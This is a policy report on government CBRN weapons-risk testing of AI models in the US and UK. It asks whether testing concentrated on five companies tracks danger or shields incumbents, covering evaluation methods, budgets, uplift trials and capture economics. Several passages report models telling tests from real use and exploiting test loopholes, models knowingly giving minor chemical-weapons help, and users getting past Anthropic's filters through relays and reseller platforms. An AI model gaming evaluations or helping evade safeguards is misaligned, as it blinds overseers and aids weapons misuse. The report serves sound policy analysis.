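# Government Weapons-Risk Testing of AI Models: Does Its Focus on a Few Companies Follow the Danger or Protect Them?

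## Who tests AI models for weapons risk, and whose models they test

Government weapons-risk testing examines whether an AI model could help someone make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, often before the public can use the model. The United States and the United Kingdom each have a small public body for this. The US body, a centre in the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. The five companies that have publicly entered such agreements are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

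All five are large American companies or belong to one. Other developers also release models, including ones that anyone can download and alter, and small ones that work with genomes or proteins rather than conversation. As far as the public record shows, governments don't test most of these models before release. People disagree about whether this pattern follows the danger or protects the five companies, and much of the disagreement depends on how the testing works.

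### What the tests look for

Testers usually describe their scope as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. (A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard, so advice alone is of limited use to a would-be builder. Many dangerous biological agents occur in nature, and much of what keeps a novice from making a usable weapon is a lack of know-how, which is the kind of thing a chatbot can supply. Public discussion therefore focuses mostly on biology.

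Tests for biological weapons risk have already changed what companies do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted on this finding even though it is weaker than a demonstration that a novice had succeeded.

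Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools that person could use. Suppose that 10 in 100 novices complete a laboratory exercise with a search engine, and 15 in 100 complete it with a search engine and a new model. The uplift is five percentage points. If the comparison group can also use an older model that anyone can download, and 14 in 100 succeed, the new model's uplift falls to one point, although the model is the same. The tester's choice of comparison therefore partly determines the result, and that choice depends on which tools are already available, including models that no government tested before release.

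Safeguards are whatever stops a model from helping with a dangerous request. Developers train the model itself to refuse. In the service around the model, they also run separate filters that check requests and answers, and they monitor accounts for suspicious use.

That difference matters because of how companies release models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send in requests, so the developer can tighten a filter, shut an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. The developer's filters and monitoring are not included in the download, a modest amount of further training can remove the model's refusals, and nobody can recall the copies.

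A pre-deployment evaluation, meaning a test before public release, requires the developer's cooperation whether the model is closed or open-weight. Government testers can download an open-weight model without permission on the day it is released, but a bad result then comes too late to prevent the release. To test a closed model with its safeguards off, they need the developer's help even after release.

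A frontier model is at or near the highest general capability of its time. A specialised biology model learns from biological data such as genomes or protein sequences, and is usually far smaller than a general chatbot model. Capability lag is the time a group of models takes to match the leaders on some measured ability. If open-weight models lag the frontier by a few months in biology, an early test of a closed frontier model gives officials a few months' warning before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

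### The testing bodies

The American centre has had three names. A 2023 executive order under President Biden led to the US AI Safety Institute, which sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 the president ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report uses "CAISI" for the centre under all three names.

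According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, observers expected the centre to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration when it was renamed, but it kept testing models and published an assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The government gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

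Its leadership has also been unsteady. In April 2026 a new director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lasted four days before officials reportedly pushed him out. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, ABC News reported, staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead officials to tone down findings in deference to the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre money and standing.

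The same story reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. The lack of any announcement about a company is some evidence that nothing happened in the first half of that year, but much weaker evidence for the second half.

CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists from several agencies that was formed in November 2024. Its first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce lets CAISI, a small measurement office, draw on experts in pathogens or weapons who have no reason to work for it full time.

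Testing AI models for nuclear risk requires experts from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Much of what a tester needs to know about weapon design is secret by law, so a company without cleared staff cannot write realistic questions or grade the answers, however much it spends. NNSA has tested Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risk since 2024.

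The British body, UK AISI, began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and the tests covered biology among other subjects. UK AISI also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, so the report's account of the field is not wholly separate from the institutions that do the testing, although Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content.

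### How a pre-deployment evaluation runs

NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the fullest official outline of the American procedure. A test begins when the developer gives government evaluators access to a model before its public release. The agreements also provide for tests after release and for joint research.

Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets evaluators measure the underlying capability. If an ordinary release version refuses to answer a question about a toxin, the evaluator learns only that the refusal worked that time, not what the model could produce without safeguards. Someone may later find a phrasing that gets past the refusal, or steal the weights. After testing the version without safeguards, the evaluator can test the release version to see how much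 effort it takes to get the same material. If dangerous material is much harder to get from the release version, the model's safety depends on the safeguards holding.

Evaluators usually start by giving the model a fixed set of questions and comparing its score with those of human specialists and earlier models. In biology, the questions are often about planning experiments or working out why one went wrong. Once the questions exist, the test takes little work to run, and anyone who has them can repeat it on another model. But a high score only shows knowledge, and a person who has been told how to do a laboratory task may still be unable to do it.

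Specialists also probe the model by hand, which is called red-teaming. A virologist or chemist works through a task with the model over many exchanges, asking follow-up questions and judging whether its advice would work or would mislead a novice. Some evaluators also run trials comparing people who have the model with people who don't, which is the most direct way to measure uplift but also the slowest. Both methods take up the time of people with rare training.

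Both methods have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. A clean result from 2026 therefore deserves somewhat less confidence than one from 2024, even if the evaluators have improved.

The May 2026 agreements allow some of the testing to take place in classified settings. To find out whether a model can reconstruct a secret, an evaluator has to compare its answer with the secret, and cannot do that on an ordinary commercial system. When testing is classified, outsiders cannot check the questions or the scoring.

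After testing, the developer gets feedback. NIST says evaluators from across government regularly provide it through the TRAINS Taskforce, and lists "driving voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of sharing information. The agreements do not create a licensing requirement, and the developer decides whether to delay a launch or add a filter. Another stated purpose is to give the government a clear view of "the state of international AI competition". ABC News contrasts this with American car safety, where government researchers crash the cars, share the data with the public and prescribe national standards. A car maker's rivals and customers can read those results, while the company and the government may be the only ones who know how an AI model did.

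### Who has an agreement

CAISI made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. They covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risk, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI next announced agreements on 5 May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding. CAISI had renegotiated the earlier terms to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

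Alongside the new agreements, NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Commentators have often repeated this figure, but it includes tests done after release as well as before. NIST did not list the models or divide the total by subject, and its phrase "national security-related capabilities and risks" covers much more than CBRN. Officials at the time were particularly worried about hacking, as *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) shows in describing the concern over Anthropic's Mythos model. The number of pre-deployment evaluations for weapons risk could be as high as about 40, but it may be much lower.

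Rozen reported that by 11 May, six days after the announcement, the Commerce Department had removed it from its website. The link first led to an error page and later to CAISI's own site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal.

Meta is the company most likely to have joined since. In June 2026 the administration was pressing it to submit its models for voluntary review, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which cited the New York Times. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) called Meta the lone holdout among major US developers. The headline *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) suggested that a signature was close. No announcement of a signed agreement had been found by early December, but CAISI now publishes so little that Meta may have signed without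 the public knowing.

"Lone holdout" implies that every other major developer has signed an agreement, but Amazon and Nvidia also build models and neither has a known agreement. Either they have signed without announcing it, or people in Washington do not count them as major developers for this purpose. The second seems more likely, but nobody has published a list of who counts. In August, the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a separate process under Executive Order 14409 concerns cyber capabilities.

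The testing agreements are separate from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the accord's signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. In December the signatories accepted dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), which names SpaceX in place of xAI, reports that each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies hire these auditors, who are not government evaluators with access to classified facts. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have no known testing agreement, and Microsoft has a testing agreement but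 is not one of the six signatories.

The table shows the situation as of early December 2026. "None known" means that no agreement with CAISI has become public, though one may still exist. The last column names the best-known model families because several companies keep their strongest models closed and release others.

| Developer | Testing agreement with CAISI | Open or closed weights |
|---|---|---|
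| Anthropic | Yes, August 2024; since updated | Closed (Claude) |
| OpenAI | Yes, August 2024; since updated | Closed (GPT flagships); open (gpt-oss) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, May 2026 | Closed (Gemini); open (Gemma) |
| Microsoft | Yes, May 2026 | Closed (MAI); open (Phi) |
| xAI | Yes, May 2026 | Closed (current Grok); open (some older Grok models) |
| Meta | None known; under government pressure to sign in June 2026 | Open (Llama); unconfirmed for Muse Spark |
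| Amazon | None known | Closed (Nova) |
| Nvidia | None known | Open (Nemotron) |
| Mistral (France) | None known | Mostly open; some closed |
| DeepSeek (China) | None known | Open |
| Moonshot (China) | None known | Open (Kimi) |
| Z.ai (China) | None known | Open (GLM) |

The companies with CAISI agreements tend to make closed models and the rest tend to make open ones, but there are exceptions. Four of the five companies with agreements also release open-weight models, and CAISI has not disclosed whether it tests those before release. Amazon keeps its main models closed and has no known agreement. Nationality fits the pattern better than openness does, because no company outside the United States has a known agreement, except arguably Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned.

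A company without an agreement may still test its own models. GSA (2025), the federal government's purchasing agency, made Meta's Llama models available across departments as open source AI. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes how Meta's scientists tested the safety of the newer Muse Spark before release, using PropensityBench, a framework that academics built with the company Scale AI. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a written plan for managing frontier risks in 2025, more than twice as many as have a known agreement with CAISI. The seven or more without one lack a check by people outside the company who can see classified information.

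### The two explanations

One explanation for the focus on a few companies is that their models pose the most danger. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, appear first in the models of the few companies that can afford to train at the frontier, and there are too few specialists in judging weapons advice to examine every company's models. A centre with $10 million a year has to set priorities, and it makes sense to start with the most capable unreleased models.

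The other is that the focus protects incumbents, the established companies already inside the agreements. They get expert feedback, a working relationship with officials and the reputation of having been tested. Smaller and open competitors face the same suspicion but have no comparable way to answer it. This amounts to an entry barrier, a burden that falls on newcomers but not on established companies. The strongest form of the charge is regulatory capture, meaning that the industry has steered public policy away from the public interest and towards its own.

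## The case that testing follows danger and scarce expertise

Defenders of the current focus argue that danger appears first at the frontier and that testers are scarce. If both are true, a government should spend its testers' time on the next frontier model, even if other models are also unsafe, because that is where testers are most likely to find something new.

Governments have held this view since they began testing. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, they signed the Bletchley Declaration, which says that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". Bengio and colleagues cite that line to explain why their second report covers only such risks. When NIST announced the May 2026 agreements, CAISI's then director, Chris Fall, called independent measurement essential to understanding "frontier AI and its national security implications". The AI Security Institute says its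 job is to give governments a scientific understanding of advanced AI so that they can act on risks as they emerge. All of them treat testing mainly as early warning, which is most useful for the newest models.

### New dangerous abilities appear first in the leading models

The main public evidence for the first premise comes from the companies' decisions about their own models. Between late May and early August 2025, three of them concluded that a new model might be close to giving a novice real help with a weapon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), protections that include filters for weapons-related requests and stronger defences against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the level at which its policy requires extra safeguards. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think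 had reached an early-warning threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, which the company sets below the level it considers critical.

None of the three companies said that its model had definitely crossed the line. Still, they ran separate tests and came to similar judgements within about ten weeks, so a quirk in one company's tests is an unlikely explanation. This evidence comes only from companies that looked, since a developer that never runs such tests has no result to announce. The decisions therefore show when the leading companies noticed the ability, but they are weaker evidence that nobody else had it.

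The companies now worry about experts as well as novices. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, tested well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Safeguards then were mostly there to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic can no longer give the same assurance about its newest models, and it released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biology. Those restrictions can also hinder medical research, which often relies on the same knowledge. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

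The public evidence on chemical weapons is thinner. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests where the model operated a computer. This is better evidence of the models' willingness to help than of how useful their help was.

In September 2026 Anthropic also published five cases of scientists who had got round its regional restrictions and used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) suggests more than the company reported, because Anthropic did not say that any of the scientists intended harm.

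In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project, at a military institute, involved altering how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. The virus causes weeks of fever and pain. The request came through a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists, and the platform's developer had set it up to send prompts Claude refused to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

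In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters confined the work to its weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. A third user had Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and the filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The remaining two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the filters hardly interfered with either. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

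These cases give the first premise some support. The scientists used relays and disguised accounts to reach American frontier models, presumably because they found them more useful than whatever they could get openly. But the cases don't show whether misuse is concentrated in frontier models, because known misuse mostly reflects where someone is monitoring. Anthropic finds misuse by monitoring its service, and it points out that companies like itself now see things that governments can't. Nobody monitors what a person does with an open-weight model on their own computer. One of the weapons cases in the same publication, about software for jamming radar, involved someone who ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. If that person had used only the self-hosted model, Anthropic would have had nothing to report.

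Other models may also get some of their abilities from the leading ones through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models. It also reports that, in its own experiments, a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology even when the copied exchanges contained little biology. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, so its claims should be treated with some caution. If they are right, though, testers who find an ability in a frontier model should expect it to appear in other models later, which makes an early test useful for more than assessing that one model.

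### Doubts about the danger

Some critics think AI adds little to the risk of biological attack, whichever model a person uses. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Lewis (2026) argues that such weapons are "easy to create, but hard to use" because they are unpredictable and may well infect the attacker. Lewis accepts that AI makes it easier to design a sophisticated weapon, but thinks it doesn't change the reasons against using one or the practical difficulty of doing so. He notes that states have built stockpiles, but the only uses he counts are attacks on a salad bar and a subway car.

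The history is less reassuring. Japan used biological weapons in China in the 1930s and 1940s, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The subway attack is presumably the one in Tokyo in 1995 by the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which used sarin, a chemical weapon. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. Making an effective biological weapon was evidently hard for them, and testers worry that a model could tell such a group what it was doing wrong. The danger of infecting oneself also deters an army more than it deters a group that wants the world to end. Lewis's point about use is stronger, since there is little public evidence that a model helps with that part.

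*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, is the best experimental evidence for doubt. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a stand-in virus, one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

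Half of the participants could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. These included models from the Claude Opus 4 series, which Anthropic had released under ASL-3 a month earlier.

Access to the models made no measurable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave people the wrong sequences and reagents. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

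The trial could still have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though mostly by margins that could be chance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far, and the group grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For novices using those models, a modest gain seems most likely and a very large one improbable.

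The trial also counts against Lewis's reason for thinking AI adds little, which is that making a weapon is already easy. Fewer than 7% of the participants in either group completed a simplified version of the work, even with the laboratory already set up and the materials already bought. Lewis may have states in mind, for which production is much easier. But the trial suggests that AI added little because the physical work stayed hard.

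Novices gain much more from AI in work done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which makes the gain sound larger than the roughly threefold rise in accuracy. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions about practical laboratory problems, the average score was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, considers the two studies together and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It also suggests that people with university-level training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

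That last point matters because the users in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists. There is no known public laboratory trial of trained people on this scale, or of novices using 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. So there is fairly good evidence that models help people plan and understand dangerous work, but only weak evidence that they help novices carry it out. Almost no public evidence settles whether they help experts carry it out.

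These doubts bear more on the value of testing than on which models to test. If the leading models of 2025 gave novices little practical help, weaker models of the same period probably gave them less, so the frontier models would still come first. But if testing prevents only a small risk, it has less benefit to weigh against any harm it does to competition.

### Too few people can run the tests

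CAISI's $10 million is a small part of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST for 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked for full funding of NIST's AI work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants a larger CAISI, puts the funding nearer $15 million because it includes part of a temporary loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people and $15 million for a little over 40, with nothing left for computing. CAISI's headcount does not appear to be public. Moving three senior officials to the White House, as in the plan that Reuters relayed in October, would be a real loss for an office of that size.

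IFP estimates that even a minimal CAISI, running core tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, including CBRN, would cost $26 million a year. Doing everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of the centre would cost about $84 million. IFP is arguing for more money, so its estimates may be high, but the administration seems to agree that CAISI needs more. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists a request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, partly for work on chemical and biological threats. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding from $844 million to $729 million. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

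UK AISI is far better off, reporting £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It still has trouble recruiting, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies to work there, and all but senior leaders earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000). IFP assumes almost exactly the same salary for a CAISI scientist. Neither government can pay close to what the companies pay the same people.

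Weapons testing also needs scarce experts. Few people can judge whether an answer about a pathogen or a nerve agent would work, and the clearance that nuclear testers need can take many months to get. A larger budget would let CAISI hire more engineers within a year, but it wouldn't increase the number of weapons designers.

Hong and colleagues' trial gives an idea of how much time laboratory work takes. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, more than 22,000 hours in total. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the trial ended, and the results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. No government could run a trial like this for every release by five companies, let alone for every developer in the world.

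Scarce expertise is a weaker explanation where tests take few resources to run. IFP notes that a good set of tests can last for years before it needs a major update. CAISI can also get outside help. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of chemistry tests from Scale AI that is meant to help agencies judge a model's risk. Running a set like that on another downloadable model takes computing time and some engineering, but not a specialist such as a virologist.

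A quick test, however, tends to underestimate what a model can do. IFP points out that evaluators have to try different set-ups to find the most a model can do, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether a failure came from the model or the test. That is a good reason to examine a few models thoroughly, but a poor one for leaving a widely downloaded model without even a quick test.

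### Choosing which model to test first

Suppose that a testing centre has one team of specialists free for a month and several models it could examine. It could compare them with a simple formula:

value of a test = chance of finding a new danger × harm from releasing the model unfixed × chance that the finding changes anything

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the ranking works, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

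| Option | Chance of finding a new danger | Harm from releasing it unfixed | Chance that the finding changes anything | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model, before release | 10% | 100 | 80% | 8.0 |
| Open-weight model, after release, without the developer's help | 4% | 300 | 5% | 0.6 |
| The same open-weight model, before release, with the developer's help | 4% | 300 | 80% | 9.6 |

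Testing the open-weight model is less likely to reveal a new danger because the model trails the frontier, so people can already get much of what it offers from other models. Its harm is three times as high because nobody can undo its release. The chance that a finding after release changes anything is 5% rather than zero because officials could still act on it, for instance by warning the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

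On these numbers, the closed frontier model scores more than ten times as high as the uncooperative open one. A centre that cared only about danger would therefore test it first, even if it had no wish to protect any company. There is also some evidence that companies act on what testers find. Xander Davies, who leads a UK AISI team that tries to break models' safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what the team finds and report back: "They actually strengthen their system with us."

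The ranking reverses when the open-weight developer gives testers access before release. The model is no more dangerous, but a bad result can now delay the release or change the model, so the value of the test rises from 0.6 to 9.6. With the table's other numbers unchanged, the open-weight model ranks first if a finding has more than about a 67% chance of changing anything. If the model were closer to the frontier and the chance of finding a new danger were 6%, that threshold would fall to 44%. A specialised biology model could be added to the same table with its own numbers.

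So the two premises can justify the present focus, but only when combined with a third factor that isn't about danger. Whether a finding changes anything depends on whether the developer cooperates before release, which depends partly on whether anyone in government has asked it to. An agreement makes a company's models more worthwhile to test, which is a reason to keep testing that company. In the table, a model from a developer that nobody has approached would come first only if testers put the chance of finding a new danger in it at more than 53%, instead of 4%.

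## The case that concentrated testing protects established companies

Each test also gives a company and the officials more experience of working together. Critics worry that a programme that keeps returning to the same five companies may end up serving them, whatever the officials intended. Economists explained decades ago how this can happen in other industries, and their theories help to separate the plausible versions of this criticism from the weak ones.

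### The economics of capture and entry

George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* is the classic statement of this argument. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He reasoned that a rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each of a few companies while costing each customer a few dollars a year, so the companies lobby for it and the customers barely notice. One of his examples was American aviation, where the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a new trunk airline since it was created in 1938.

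Later writers described how this can happen without bribes, when officials depend on an industry for information and gradually come to see problems as the industry does. CAISI is exposed to that risk because it can't get unreleased models without the companies' goodwill.

Economists disagree about what counts as an entry barrier. In his 1956 book *Barriers to New Competition*, Joe Bain included anything that lets established companies keep prices above the competitive level without attracting newcomers. The huge cost of training a frontier model is a barrier by that definition. George Stigler counted only costs that newcomers have to bear and established companies do not. His definition excludes the cost of training, because Anthropic and OpenAI had to pay it too.

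The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about whether weapons testing creates a barrier to entry. If every developer must spend the same amount on tests, there is no barrier by Stigler's definition, though there may be one by Bain's if the expense favours large producers. If the government tests five companies and a sixth cannot be tested at any price, there would be a barrier by both definitions, provided that being tested benefits a company.

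Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. In a hypothetical example, a large AI company sells 100 units of service at $10 each. Each unit costs it $8, so it makes $200. Its small competitors each sell 10 units at the same price, but their cost is $10 a unit, so they break even. A new rule then makes every company spend $50 on testing, which adds 50 cents to the large company's cost per unit and $5 to a small company's. Small companies start to close, and with less competition the price rises to $11. If the large company still sells 100 units, it now makes $250 after paying for its tests.

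The large company gains whenever the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does, as long as its sales hold up. The strategy fails if enough rivals can ignore the rule, because they will hold the price down. This limits the strategy in AI, where some of the cheapest competitors are Chinese developers of open-weight models. An American testing rule would reach them only if it also restricted the use of their models in the United States.

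### Who makes the charge

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm backs AI start-ups, made this argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an old story about Prohibition, in which Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers because they profited from it. Andreessen counted AI chief executives who ask for regulation among the bootleggers, and warned of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-up and open-source competition.

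In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He feared that a handful of companies would end up controlling AI. The same month, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source".

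David Sacks brought the charge into government in October 2025 when, as President Trump's adviser on AI, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology and has repeated the accusation several times in 2026.

All four had something to gain from lighter rules. Andreessen, Ng and Sacks invest in start-ups, and LeCun worked for what was then the leading American developer of open-weight models. That is a reason to check their claims, as well as those of the companies they accuse. More importantly, none of their statements is about CAISI's agreements. Andreessen, LeCun and Ng were attacking proposals for licences and limits on open models in 2023, before the American institute had signed any agreements. Applying their argument to testing requires explaining how a test helps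 the company that undergoes it. Testing may help in two main ways, as a credential that outsiders cannot get or as a cost that large companies can bear more easily than small ones.

### Testing as a credential

Expert feedback is the best-documented benefit that testing may bring a company. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent could have taken control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said that government testers had found a method that got many different questions past its filters for weapons-related requests, and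 that it had redesigned part of the system as a result.

A competitor could hire a private firm to look for ordinary security flaws, but it could not hire one with access to nuclear secrets. However, much of the help the companies described concerned filters and monitoring around a closed model, and such help would do little for an open-weight developer. That developer would gain more from learning before release whether the model itself is dangerous. Exclusion from testing therefore disadvantages open competitors, though probably less than the companies' enthusiasm for the feedback would suggest.

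Familiarity with officials became more valuable in the summer of 2026. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a post on a personal blog, describes meetings on 3 and 4 August at which the White House discussed its new testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. More than two months later the administration had not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed its coverage and who had access to it among the unknowns for outsiders. A start-up can't prepare for rules it cannot read, while four of its largest competitors have discussed them with the White House. This comes closer than anything else on the public record to a barrier in Stigler's sense. It results more from secrecy than from testing, though, and the administration could remove it by publishing the framework.

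Being close to the government has also hurt Anthropic, one of the first two companies to sign. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to the company's Fable 5 model in June 2026. That month Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who generally opposes AI regulation, said the administration's priorities seemed to have shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic", according to the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). Nearly two years of cooperation with government testers had not protected the company much. If the AI industry had acquired its regulator in the way Stigler described, it presumably would not have let this happen to one of its leading companies.

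The evidence on customers is thinner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that competitors became much more interested in the practice once a few recruits told them this, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, a reputation for safety has commercial value, and a government test could add to it. But CAISI does not issue a pass mark and most of its results stay private, so a company can say that officials tested its model but usually can't prove that it did well. The lack of an agreement has not shut a developer out of government business either, since agencies could already use Meta's Llama. No developer is publicly known to have lost a customer because CAISI had not tested its model.

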